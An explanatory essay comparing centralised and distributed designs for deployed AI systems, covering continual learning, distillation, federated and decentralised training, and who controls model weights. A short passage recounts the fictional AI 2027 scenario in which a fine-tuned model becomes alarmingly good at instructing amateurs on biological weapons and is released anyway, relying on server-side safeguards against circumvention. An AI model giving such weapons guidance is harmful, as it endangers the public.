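# Centralised and distributed architectures for deployed AI systems, and who controls them

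## What centralised and distributed mean for a deployed AI system

An AI system is deployed when it leaves its developer's test environment and starts to do work for users, such as answering customers' questions or writing software. By then, someone has decided whether the system will keep learning, which computers it will run on, and who may change it or switch it off. These decisions make up the system's architecture, which writers on the subject usually classify as centralised or distributed.

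A fully centralised design would have one large model, a central learner, that keeps learning from the experience of all its deployed copies and offshoots. Its owner would release smaller models derived from it for particular tasks. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, favours a modular version, made of parts that a developer can train, replace or restrict separately. In a fully distributed design, many models would learn separately under different owners, and nobody would gather all the experience in one place. Most systems in use today fit neither description well, partly because "centralised" covers several properties that need not occur together.

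### The basic terms

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a network of simple units, and each connection between two units has a number called a weight. The weights determine how the model behaves, and whoever holds them can run, copy and alter it. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little until the network gives useful outputs. For a hotel chain that wants an assistant for its guests, training turns a network that produces gibberish into one that can read a question about late check-out and write a sensible reply. The result of training is a file containing the final weights.

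Inference means running the trained model. Each time a guest types a question, a computer uses the same file of numbers to work out a reply, without changing the file. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on narrower material. The chain might fine-tune a general model on its own past correspondence so that the assistant learns the house style and refund rules.

Continual learning changes a model after release so that it keeps what it learns from new experience. An assistant with this ability would learn from a week of complaints that the airport bus no longer stops outside, and would still have that information a year later. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a developer trains a model on something new. After a month of training on spa bookings, for example, the assistant might start getting the parking charges wrong. Researchers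 first saw the effect in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it is just as inevitable in modern language models.

Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of another. The chain could collect a large model's answers to a hundred thousand sample questions and use them to train a small model cheap enough to run at every front desk. Open weights are weights that a developer publishes so that others can run and modify the model on their own machines. With open weights, the chain could run its assistant on its own computer and have no further dealings with the developer.

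Whichever option the chain chooses, the deployed model is the one that answers the guests. Its operator is the organisation that can update, restrict or switch off the model, and this does not have to be the hotel.

### Where a model learns, where it runs and who controls it

Someone who calls the hotel's assistant "centralised" may be describing where the model is trained (in one company's data centre or in many places), where it runs when a guest uses it, or who holds the rights to change or stop it. The location of the machines is a poor guide to who holds those rights. A model can run on a million phones while one company controls it and sends out each update.

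Federated learning is distributed in some respects and centralised in others. Many devices each train a copy of a shared model on data that stays on the device. They send only the changes to the weights to a coordinator, which combines them into a new shared version. Phones can improve a keyboard's word suggestions this way without uploading what their owners type.

| Arrangement | Where the learning happens | Where the model runs | Who can change or stop it |
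|---|---|---|---|
| A model that its maker serves over the internet | In data centres under the maker's direction, before release | In data centres of the maker or its cloud partners | The maker |
| A company's fine-tuned model on a rented cloud | At the base model's developer, then on rented machines | On rented machines | The company, within limits set by the cloud provider and by the owner of a closed base model |
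| An open-weight model on a user's own machine | At the developer; afterwards on the user's machine, if the user fine-tunes it | On the user's machine | The user, for that copy |
| Federated learning | On many devices or sites | Usually on the same devices | The coordinator, for the shared model; participants can drop out |

A company's control over a model it has fine-tuned depends heavily on whether the base model is open or closed. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its Composer model on an open-source base using the infrastructure of Fireworks, a cloud company. The developer of an open base cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. A company that fine-tunes a closed model has less security. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a customer's fine-tuned model stops working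 when OpenAI retires the base model, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs.

Open weights move control to the user, but the user still needs hardware to run the model. For one person, a single machine can now be enough. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that an Apple M3 Ultra machine with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Serving such a model to a large public requires specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters and cost more than most organisations can afford. The owners of those clusters, and the governments that regulate them, therefore keep some control over the large-scale use of a model that anyone may download.

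Federated learning, by contrast, distributes training across the participants, but the coordinator may still choose the starting model, set the rule for combining the participants' changes and decide when to release a new version. A hospital that joins such a scheme keeps its records on its own systems, but joining does not in itself give it a say in how the shared model develops.

### One coordinator with many sites, or many independent parties

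The same confusion affects talk about training. "Distributed training" used to mean training on several GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Kryś and colleagues regard that meaning as obsolete because every large model now needs many GPUs. They propose calling training distributed when a central entity coordinates it across physically distant pools of computing power, and decentralised when a community contributes the computing power and no central entity coordinates the process. Their example of distributed training is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, which was trained on the machines of many contributors in many places. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained at one site under one coordinator.

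Companies spread training runs across several sites mainly because the runs need so much electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few sites can supply that much.

The usual technique is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of the training data to calculate how the weights should change. The sites then exchange these changes, average them and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical. The exchange is the bottleneck. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, processing a batch of data takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the public internet takes 60, so the chips spend only 6.25% of their time on training. Newer methods let each site work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges,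 which raises that share to over 97% in the same example.

The company keeps control even when it trains the system across distant data centres. It picks the data and the training objective, decides when the run ends, and holds the finished weights. Distributed training can therefore produce a system under centralised control, and the word "distributed" in a technical report does not necessarily mean that the system has several owners.

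Decentralised training would change who controls a training run. In the peer-to-peer networks that its supporters want to build, anyone could contribute chips without approval, other members would check the work by cryptographic proof, and the run would continue if some machines dropped out. A court or regulator would have no obvious party to address. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, and that models of about 10 billion weights produced by decentralised training projects scored below conventionally trained models of similar size. Those projects aimed mainly to show that such training was feasible, so the scores are weak evidence about its limits.

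### How suppliers deploy leading models now

Leading suppliers issue fixed versions of their models. A supplier trains a model, tests it, freezes the weights and sells access under a model ID, the name that customers' software uses to call it. Anthropic makes the firmest promise. Its *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID and gives an improved version a new one. Google says only that stable versions of its Gemini models "usually don't change". The launches of November 2026 followed the same pattern. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November, each with its own ID and none with open weights.

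Even researchers who want to end this routine describe it as normal. *SoftModel* (2026), which proposes models that grow new structure while in service, starts from the fact that developers almost always set the weights in training and then hold them constant. Downes (2026) makes the same observation in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a comment of 27 November on a paper about a model that adjusts its own weights.

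A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic warns that the software around a model, including the safety classifiers that screen requests and replies, can change while the model's ID stays the same. A supplier can also sell one model in two forms. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has approved.

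Some model names also refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the name "chat-latest", which leads to the newest model in ChatGPT, moved to a new version in June, August and October. A developer who requests a specific version gets the same weights every time, but someone who opens ChatGPT may be using a different model from last month's.

Forgetting is one reason to freeze a model's weights, even though users supply so much new experience. Another is that every assurance about a model applies to one particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released model accumulates: benchmark results, reviews by testers who try to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside body's sign-off. If the weights change, all of these describe a model that is no longer in service. Gabe Goodhart of IBM describes what customers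 expect in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, saying, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that updated itself after every conversation would also be open to sabotage by anyone who wanted to teach it abuse.

Cursor comes closest to an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a learning loop, a cycle in which use produces data, the data improve the model and the improved model goes back into use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with Composer and turns the users' reactions into a training signal. It adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result for regressions and, if the tests go well, releases it. The full cycle takes about five hours. Each release stays fixed while it is in use, so this is still a series of frozen models, though a very fast one.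 But Cursor does pool its users' experience and feed it back to them several times a day, as a central learner would, on a single product.

Suppliers also sell models in families. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports the same price as Luna's for Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model. Suppliers have only partly disclosed how many of these small models are distilled from larger ones. The clearest case is Google, which distils its small Flash models from its larger Pro models, as Dean explains in Latent Space's interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. He adds that Google also has internal models it does not necessarily intend to release, and that over several generations each new Flash has matched or beaten the previous Pro. OpenAI describes GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a voice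 model, as distilled, but its launch note for Luna does not explain how the company made it, so a low price and a shared family name do not prove that a small model was distilled from a larger one.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that many laboratories now use distillation to merge several specialist models, such as one trained for mathematics and another for coding, into a single model of the same size, so distillation does not always go from a larger model to a smaller one.

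"Memory" features are the part of present practice that most resembles continual learning, but they mostly work differently. When Claude appears to remember a user, Transformer explains, the system has stored notes from earlier chats in a separate database and looks them up when needed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) illustrates the difference. The researchers train a model on twenty facts, one after another, and then ask questions without showing it the facts, so anything it learned from the training must be stored in its altered weights. For comparison, they take the original model, without further training, and put the fact in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question.

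Stored memory belongs with the comparison case. It changes what the model reads, and can change the reply a great deal, but the weights are the same for every user. If the hotel's assistant notes that a guest is allergic to feathers, it can offer that guest a different pillow next year, and deleting the note removes the knowledge completely. The note does not make the assistant better at dealing with allergies in general. For that, the supplier would have to collect such conversations and train a new version on them, as Cursor does with the programmers who use it.

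## One central model that keeps learning: the design and the case for it

Cursor's learning loop serves one product and one kind of work. To do the same for every kind of work, a supplier would need a model that can learn new skills without being retrained from scratch, and a way to turn that model into something cheap enough for millions of people to use. In the February 2025 podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dean and Shazeer how they would build such a model. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and he and Dean were two of the three leaders of Google's Gemini project. They developed their proposal in conversation, often joking, and reported no experiments on it.

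### A model made of unequal parts

Patel had asked whether something fundamental forces developers to start again with each generation instead of improving the same model over time. Dean began his answer with mixture-of-experts models, which already included Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a router that learns which of them should handle each token. Only a few experts process any one token, so the model can hold a great deal of knowledge and still use little computation to answer.

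Dean finds this structure too regular. All the experts are the same size, and the paths through them rejoin almost immediately, so the model has no long separate branch for mathematics or for pictures of cats. He would like experts that differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in the amount of computation they use, and some long branches that rejoin the network much later. To give the model more expertise in an area, its developers would add capacity there and train it further. Dean takes the idea from the brain, which has regions with different specialities.

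Dean also wants separate teams to develop the parts. At present, a developer chooses one mixture of training data for the whole model, so including more text in other languages, for example, may leave less room for code. Under his scheme, a few people who care about Southeast Asian languages could put together very good data, train a module on it and connect it to the larger model, while another group did the same for the programming language Haskell. He imagines a hundred such teams around Google and others around the world. The model would keep improving without anyone retraining all of it, which Dean calls "kind of a form of continual learning".

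Shazeer liked this but said developers tend to start from scratch because the field is moving fast and they find out what works by comparing complete training runs. Dean replied that a developer could freeze a version of the whole model, swap in a new variant of a single module and measure the difference. Shazeer then conceded that the modular approach might even speed up research, since improving one part could take far less compute than retraining everything.

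The layout of the hardware would also shape the model. Dean proposes dense connections between units on the same chip, fewer between neighbouring chips, and fewer still between data centres in different cities, which would exchange only the most important information.

### How each module would keep growing

Google already distils whole models, as it does when it makes Flash from Pro. Dean suggested doing the same to each module, again and again, in the background:

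1. A module exists in a large version and a much smaller one, and the large version continually teaches the small one.
2. When the small version has learned what it can, the system deletes the large one.
3. The system adds a block of new capacity to the small version.
4. Further training fills the new capacity with things the small version does not know, and the cycle starts again.

Dean pictures this cycle running in a thousand places in the model at once. Suppose a module for hotel bookings has 10 billion weights, and a version with 1 billion can learn to reproduce its behaviour. Deleting the large version frees 9 billion weights, so the module can grow back to its old size as it learns new material. The scheme depends on how faithfully the small version copies the large one. If each round preserved 99% of what the module could do, and nothing restored the rest, ten rounds would leave only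 about 90%. Dean said the scheme "seems like it would work reasonably well", but gave no figures.

The cycle could also let the central model move to a new architecture. Patel asked what would happen if Shazeer invented a better one. Dean answered that distillation can convert a model from one form into another, and that a developer could do this module by module.

Each module would come in several sizes, so the router could match the amount of computation to the difficulty of the query. It would send an easy mathematics problem to a tiny distilled version of a module and a hard one to the full-size version. Dean thinks a very hard request should get 10,000 times as much computation as a very easy one, perhaps even a million times as much. On a hard request, the model might make one pass, examine the result and then call other modules.

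The router learns from examples, so nobody has to specify what each module is for. People can sometimes work out a module's function by inspecting what it receives. Shazeer recalled that in the first mixture-of-experts paper one expert received words for cylindrical objects. Dean doubts that anyone needs to understand every part as long as the whole behaves well. That may be true for answering queries, but it is harder to reconcile with the access rules he also proposes, because an operator that wants to withhold a module has to know what it contains. If a particular team trained the module on a chosen set of data, there is at least a record of its origin.

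### Restricted modules and the model that users receive

Dean proposed that everyone would share a large base model, with some modules open only to certain users. Google could train modules on its internal data and reserve them for employees. Other companies could have their own modules, which Google would run through its cloud service. If Google could use some YouTube data only within YouTube, it could train a module on that data that only YouTube's products use. Shazeer suggested adding a personal module for one person's private data. A hotel chain could use this arrangement to keep its correspondence out of the models its competitors use, but Google would still own the base model, the router and the machines.

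This system would be awkward to serve directly. Dean calls it a "weird, constantly evolving thing" whose parts might not communicate very efficiently, so he proposes distilling again before serving it. The operator would choose a task that users care about, train a compact model to do it as the large one would, and repeat this as often as it liked, "once a day, once an hour". The hotel's assistant would be a fixed model for that hour or day, until a newer one replaced it. Cursor's five-hour cycle falls within that range, but Dean's schedule would require a fresh distillation for every task that had its own model.

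Neither Dean nor Shazeer claimed that Google was close to this. Dean said it was a "pretty different way of operating" from the way Google developed Gemini. Google trained Gemini on its Pathways system, which can update different pieces of a model at different times, but didn't use some of those capabilities. Before going further, Dean wanted evidence that the approach was right and had substantial benefits. He expected some of the benefits, such as letting many teams work in parallel, to be hard to measure. Shazeer thought distillation was too slow and would welcome a technique that could go "instantly" from the giant model to a phone.

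They said much less about where the new training data would come from. A team that collects Thai texts is a very different source from a million conversations with customers. Other writers make the fuller arguments for a model that learns from the work of its own deployed copies.

### Other versions of the central learner

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) expects centralised learning to dominate the development of advanced AI agents, for reasons he illustrates with self-driving cars. Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and it used the experience of the whole fleet to improve the software in a central development process. Drexler argues that a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete in performance or safety. He thinks people imagine advanced AI systems learning individually because humans, the only intelligent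 agents they have known, each learn mainly from personal experience.

Drexler does not, however, want one undifferentiated system. He sees no compelling advantage in looking for a single training objective that could teach a system to converse, drive and do AI research. Narrower components, each trained in depth, can support one another. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a component that has learned about children elsewhere can help a car. Dean also wants specialised parts, but Drexler recommends pooling experience across agents "that share similar tasks". His argument supports one learner for a fleet of cars and another for a translation service, and does not show that merging their experience would help.

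Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a single company that does merge all its AI systems' experience. Patel assumes that AI systems can already do almost anything a human worker can. The company's central model, "mega-Sundar", is named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It continually creates specialised, distilled copies, which work as managers, engineers and negotiators, and then reabsorbs what they have learned. A human chief executive depends on filtered reports, whereas mega-Sundar might learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel expects it to combine these lessons more efficiently than it could by averaging changes to the weights. It might use written summaries, internal representations that the models share, or precise edits to particular weights. He doesn't work out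 any of these methods, and he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Patel thinks that facts take up little room in a model. Llama-7B, with only 7 billion weights, already holds more knowledge about particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has, so a copy that works as a plumber would not need to forget physics. He expects the copies to differ mainly in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which seem to need many more weights. If he is right, Dean's small deployed models could keep broad factual knowledge, and the hard part of distillation would be preserving their skills.

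Patel also explains why one such firm might not absorb the whole economy. Firms tend to grow when internal coordination becomes easier, and copies of one model would coordinate very easily. But a firm needs the market to test its internal plans through profit and loss, and a very large firm risks losing that test. Patel takes this point about market tests from the essayist Gwern Branwen. Patel still expects firms to become much larger than they are now.

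*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-2 never finishes training. From January 2027, OpenBrain updates the model's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. By March, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data, and two more are updating the weights. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves solving long tasks, and keeps adding games, coding challenges and research problems for the model to practise on. Agent-2 therefore learns mostly from practice that its owner arranges, whereas Tesla's fleet supplies training data as a by-product of customers' driving.

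Part of OpenBrain's later progress comes from a technique called iterated distillation and amplification. The company uses far more computing power than usual on each problem, for instance by letting a model think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach the same results quickly, which is the distillation step, and repeats the process with the new model. The method has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 models will judge less clear-cut work well enough for the method to be used there too.

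In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research. Late in 2026 it gives the public Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to fine-tune. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The dates are guesses. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their median estimates were somewhat later.

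Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, would release a model before it had learned any particular job. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), but little else is known about it. In Patel's interview with him, Sutskever pointed out that people start with a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He would build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows rather little, and send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. When Patel compared this to a worker joining an organisation, Sutskever agreed.

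Patel then argued that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy at the same time, and the model combined what they learned, it would in effect become superintelligent, because humans cannot merge their minds in this way. This would be true even if no AI system ever improved its own software. He asked whether Sutskever expected broad deployment to cause an "intelligence explosion". Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, but that its speed was hard to predict because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. In that answer he did not say whether he thought merging would produce superintelligence.

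Later Patel asked why the first company with such a learner would not keep most of the gains. Sutskever expected rivals to produce something similar and push prices down, as they had with earlier advances. He also expected companies to specialise. One might put so much computing and experience into becoming excellent at litigation that others would not want to repeat the effort. Patel objected that a single company could assign a copy to learn each job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument", but had a strong intuition that things would go differently. He offered little support for it, and Patel's argument depends on a learner that nobody had built.

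Patel and Sutskever also disagree about how much adding copies helps. In his essay, Patel argues that a large population of AI workers would produce more new ideas, as large human societies have. Sutskever expects diminishing returns from copies of the same mind. He told Patel he was unsure how much literal copies of himself would add, since research benefits from people who think differently. Pooling may therefore help more by combining the workers' observations than by producing new ideas, unless the copies come to differ through their work.

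Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. He thought current methods would make some progress and then stall, though The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements while "something important" remained missing. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points to the same gap, noting that developers have to put great effort into designing high-quality demonstrations and practice environments, which suggests that their models lack the core ability to learn that a true AGI would have.

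### What a supplier gains by pooling experience

Suppose a supplier has 10,000 copies of an assistant working in hotels, each handling 50 cases a day, and that one case in 100,000 involves a relative writing about the bill of a guest who died during the stay. Together the copies handle 500,000 cases a day, so a central learner receives five examples of this situation daily. A copy that learns only from its own work encounters it about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

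The gap matters even more if the model needs many examples, say, a hundred such letters, to learn how to answer them well. The central learner would have them in 20 days, and the isolated copy in nearly 550 years. Hotels receive the same number of letters either way, but if the copies learn separately, only about one in six will see such a letter in a given year, and the others won't benefit from what it learns.

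Pooling adds much less for common situations. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a single copy sees it every other day, which may well be often enough. The central learner would see it 5,000 times a day, and most of those examples would teach it nothing new. The argument from experience is therefore strongest for work where rare cases matter a great deal, such as driving.

The example assumes that the cases are comparable. Five letters from five countries may raise five different questions of inheritance law, leaving the central learner with one example of each. It also assumes that the supplier may use the letters. If hotels with nine-tenths of the cases refuse to share theirs, the central learner gets one example every two days. Finally, it assumes that someone records how each case turned out, and that training on the cases improves the model's replies without damaging its other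 skills. Tesla's cars provide unusually comparable cases because they all do much the same job. A model that worked in every occupation would have far more experience, but a much smaller share of it would be relevant to any one job.

Drexler states that *N* agents sharing their experience can gather a given amount of it in 1/*N* of the time one agent would need. He adds that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular agent will encounter that error is at most 1/*N*, because the correction made after one agent's mishap protects all the others.

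Much depends on how promptly the supplier releases a correction. In the hotel example, a new letter of this kind arrives somewhere every 4.8 hours on average. Even if the model could learn from a single example, about five hotels would receive the letter before the correction reached them if the supplier released a new model once a day. With hourly releases, the correction would usually arrive before the second letter. The difference between Dean's "once a day" and "once an hour" therefore matters in practice, provided the supplier can also test a new version in that time. Drexler lists testing before release as a benefit of central learning because the developer can catch common errors before users meet them and leave rare ones to later updates.

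Pooling also saves human attention. Suppose assistants need a person's advice in a thousand different situations, and giving it takes ten minutes each time. If 10,000 copies learned separately and each eventually met every situation, people would spend about 1.7 million hours teaching them. If the copies shared what they learned, people would spend about 167 hours. Drexler makes this point about supervision in general, arguing that it might be an intolerable burden with independent agents but a small one with a large pooled fleet. A receptionist who corrected the assistant would help every other hotel, and would have less to correct because receptionists elsewhere were correcting it too.

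### Cheaper training and serving

Once a model has learned something, its owner can copy the result for almost nothing. Humans can't copy what they learn, and Drexler notes that teaching children elementary mathematics takes millions of person-years every year because each child has to learn it separately. A model's training cost per copy falls as the number of copies rises. A $10 million course in hotel law would make no sense for one assistant, but spread over 10,000 copies it comes to $1,000 each. Patel concludes that a firm could afford to give its AI workers far deeper expertise than any employee has, including the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field.

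A frozen model also spreads its training cost over all its users, so this part of the case applies to much of current practice. A central learner would extend the saving to what the model learns after release. If each owner had to train its own model on new material, thousands of them could end up paying to teach their models the same thing.

Serving the model centrally is also more efficient. Shazeer explained to Patel that modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. A chip that fetches the model's weights from memory to answer a single request spends most of its time waiting. Large suppliers therefore serve users in big batches, because a chip that handles hundreds of requests together can use the same weights for all of them.

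Modular models need especially large batches because each request uses only some of the modules. If a model has 100 modules and each request needs five, a batch of 1,000 requests sends an average of 50 to each module, which keeps the chips busy. A single business with 20 requests at a time would send an average of one to each, which Shazeer describes as "massively inefficient". The business would also have to keep the whole model in memory, including the parts it rarely used. An operator with a large number of users could make several copies of a popular module to share the load, and move an obscure one, such as Dean's example of an expert on Tahitian dance, to slower, cheaper memory.

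Patel suggested that if this became the best way to build models, only companies of a certain size and sophistication could do it. Shazeer agreed that the operator would need at least enough fast memory to hold the whole model. Dean replied that the model need not grow to fill a data centre. The efficiency argument therefore favours operators with many users, though how many they would need depends on how large and varied the modules became. The argument is weaker for tasks that a small distilled model can do well, because such a model can run on modest hardware.

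### One place to correct faults and watch use

Central control also lets the operator fix errors in one place. In Drexler's account, developers who find an error in a fleet correct the software once and send the new version to every agent, without having to persuade thousands of separate owners to install it. An update could also spread a new fault to every agent, so the benefit depends on testing. Dean told Patel that AI systems could explore ideas for better algorithms, but that humans should decide which ones to adopt in the underlying system. Shazeer expected models to do much of the checking, because he thought recognising a dangerous output was easier than producing one.

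An operator that serves a model over the internet can also see how people use it. Dean considers serving a model this way one of the tools for safety, since the supplier can limit what the model does. Shazeer wanted to restrict users as little as possible, but he would not let someone take the model and make "a million evil software engineers". *AI 2027* describes a similar case, in which an outside evaluator fine-tunes Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons before its release, and the model becomes alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. OpenBrain releases it to the public anyway. The model resists attempts to get round its safeguards, so terrorists can do little with it as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers, but the government fears that someone will get hold of the weights.

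This advantage conflicts with one of Shazeer's own wishes. A distilled model that ran entirely on a user's phone would be cheap and quick, but the operator would no longer see each request as it came in and could not recall the weights if the user extracted them.

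## Many models that learn separately: the designs and the case for them

Under Dean's scheme of restricted modules, Google would still own most of what a hotel chain's assistant depended on. Supporters of distributed designs think the chain, or a group it belongs to, should own whatever a model learns from the chain's work. Their proposals take four main forms.

| Design | What learns, and where | What the parties share | Who owns the result |
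|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own loop on a general model | A layer of tests, records and training material, inside the company | The general model, which many companies rent | The company owns the layer; the supplier owns the model |
| Specialised models joined by a router | Each specialist, on its own task | Requests and replies | The owner of each specialist; whoever runs the router decides which ones get work |
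| Federated learning | A copy of one model at each participant | New weights, or changes to the weights | Whoever the participants agree on, often the coordinator |
| Joint training by independent parties | One model, on many contributors' machines | Computing power and training updates | Everyone, if the weights are open; in some proposals, the contributors |

### A company's own learning loop

On 14 June 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted an essay on X about how companies can survive when their expertise is absorbed into AI models and sold to others. He thinks companies worry too much about which model is best. The Free Press Journal's *You can never offload human learning* quotes his main claim, that "the real opportunity" lies in "building a learning loop on top of models".

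Nadella wants every company to build two kinds of capital. Human capital is the knowledge, judgment, relationships, ingenuity and pattern recognition of its people. Token capital is the AI capability that the company builds and owns. He expects people to become more valuable as token capital grows, because they set the goals, build relationships and connect one field with another. Without their direction, he says, "you have compute running in circles" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella On The Future Of AI*, 2026). Earlier digital systems helped people do their work, but Nadella sees AI as the first technology that lets people and machines continuously learn from each other.

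The Indian Express, in *Don't let a few models eat everything* (2026), explains the three parts of this loop:

- Private evals are a company's own tests of whether a model is getting better at what the business cares about. The hotel chain might use 2,000 past complaints for which it knows how the guest responded.
- Private reinforcement learning environments are practice settings in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. The chain could build a simulated front desk from its real bookings and refund decisions.
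- A queryable knowledge base holds the company's institutional memory in searchable form, including, say, what the night manager in Leeds has learned about coach parties.

Each improvement in the work should produce better training material, which should improve the next round. Nadella calls the result a "hill climbing machine" and expects companies that start early to build an advantage that rivals will find hard to copy, even after the next big model arrives. The press accounts of the essay include no measurements to support this. If he is right, the gains might go to the leading company in each industry rather than spread across the industry.

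His test of control is whether a company can replace the general model with a newer one and keep the "company veteran" expertise it has built up. Tests, records and practice environments work with any model, but fine-tuned weights belong to one base model, so the chain would have to keep its training material and repeat the fine-tuning on the new one. Suppose its old system handled 1,800 of the 2,000 test complaints well, and the new model at first handles 1,500. If the knowledge base and a fresh round of training bring the score back to 1,800, the chain owned its expertise. If the score stays at 1,500, some of that expertise was in weights the chain could not transfer.

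The essay also makes a political argument against a world in which a few models "eat everything they see" and take all the economic returns. Nadella compares this to the first phase of globalisation, when GDP figures looked healthy while outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies. He says there is "no societal permission" for AI to do the same to entire industries. His alternative is a "frontier ecosystem" in which companies, industries and countries each own the loop that holds their knowledge. He draws on an old rule that software platforms thrive when other companies create more value on them than the owner takes.

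Microsoft is such an owner, and it would profit if models were replaceable and customers built their loops with its tools. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella says he wants to build "a multi-tenant learning system" that gives everybody a hill-climbing machine. In a multi-tenant system, many customers use the same installation while the provider keeps their data apart. He told Latent Space (2026) that a company could put a "hill climbing scaffold" around a model, collect traces of its own work and make a specialist. Microsoft's interest doesn't refute the argument, but Nadella's test covers only the model. A chain that wants to be independent should also ask whether it could move its tests, environments and records to another cloud provider.

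Engram goes further and proposes that every team have its own model, which trains constantly. The chain's reservations desk and its kitchens would each have a learner fitted to their own work. But each learner would have less experience, so it might go years without a case that a pooled learner would get every day. Constant training would also put much of a team's knowledge in the weights, which makes Nadella's replacement test harder to pass, and somebody would have to check whether each model had lost skills.

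### Specialised models and a router

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling on other software where needed. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from a project at the chip maker Nvidia, Belcak and colleagues argue that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive and do not need a large general model. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

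When a guest emails the hotel to cancel, one small model could recognise the request and another could extract the booking number and dates. Ordinary code would then look up the refund rule, and a large model would write the reply only if the case was unusual. Either a language model or a fixed program can decide which model to call, a role known as the router or orchestrator. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends the same division of labour between small and large models, with large models kept for the hardest cases, such as reasoning across many steps, judgments that affect safety, and very long documents.

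Belcak and colleagues describe how a company could convert an agent built on a large model:

1. Record the agent's calls to the model and to other software, apart from its conversations with people.
2. Remove personal and confidential data. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model.
3. Group the examples into recurring tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
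5. Fine-tune it on the examples, if useful by distilling the large model's answers.
6. Retrain the specialists and the router from time to time on new records.

This is another learning loop, and the company that keeps the records can own the specialists. But if those specialists learn by distillation, they start out as imitations of a central supplier's model.

Belcak and colleagues cite several capable small models. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion weights, matched 30-billion-weight models on common-sense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Belcak and colleagues chose these examples to argue for small models, and the large models they were compared with are now old. The results show that a small model can do well on a particular kind of work, which is all this design requires,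 but not that today's small models equal today's large ones.

Belcak and colleagues most often meet the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that developers can design small models differently, fine-tune them for the task and let them use more computation on each answer. They add that an agent breaks a complex problem into pieces so simple that broad understanding adds little. This last reply depends on the problem being divided well. If a woman writes to cancel her father's hotel booking because he has died, a model that extracts dates will get the dates right but leave out his death, which matters most. A router that doesn't recognise this kind of message won't send it to the large model.

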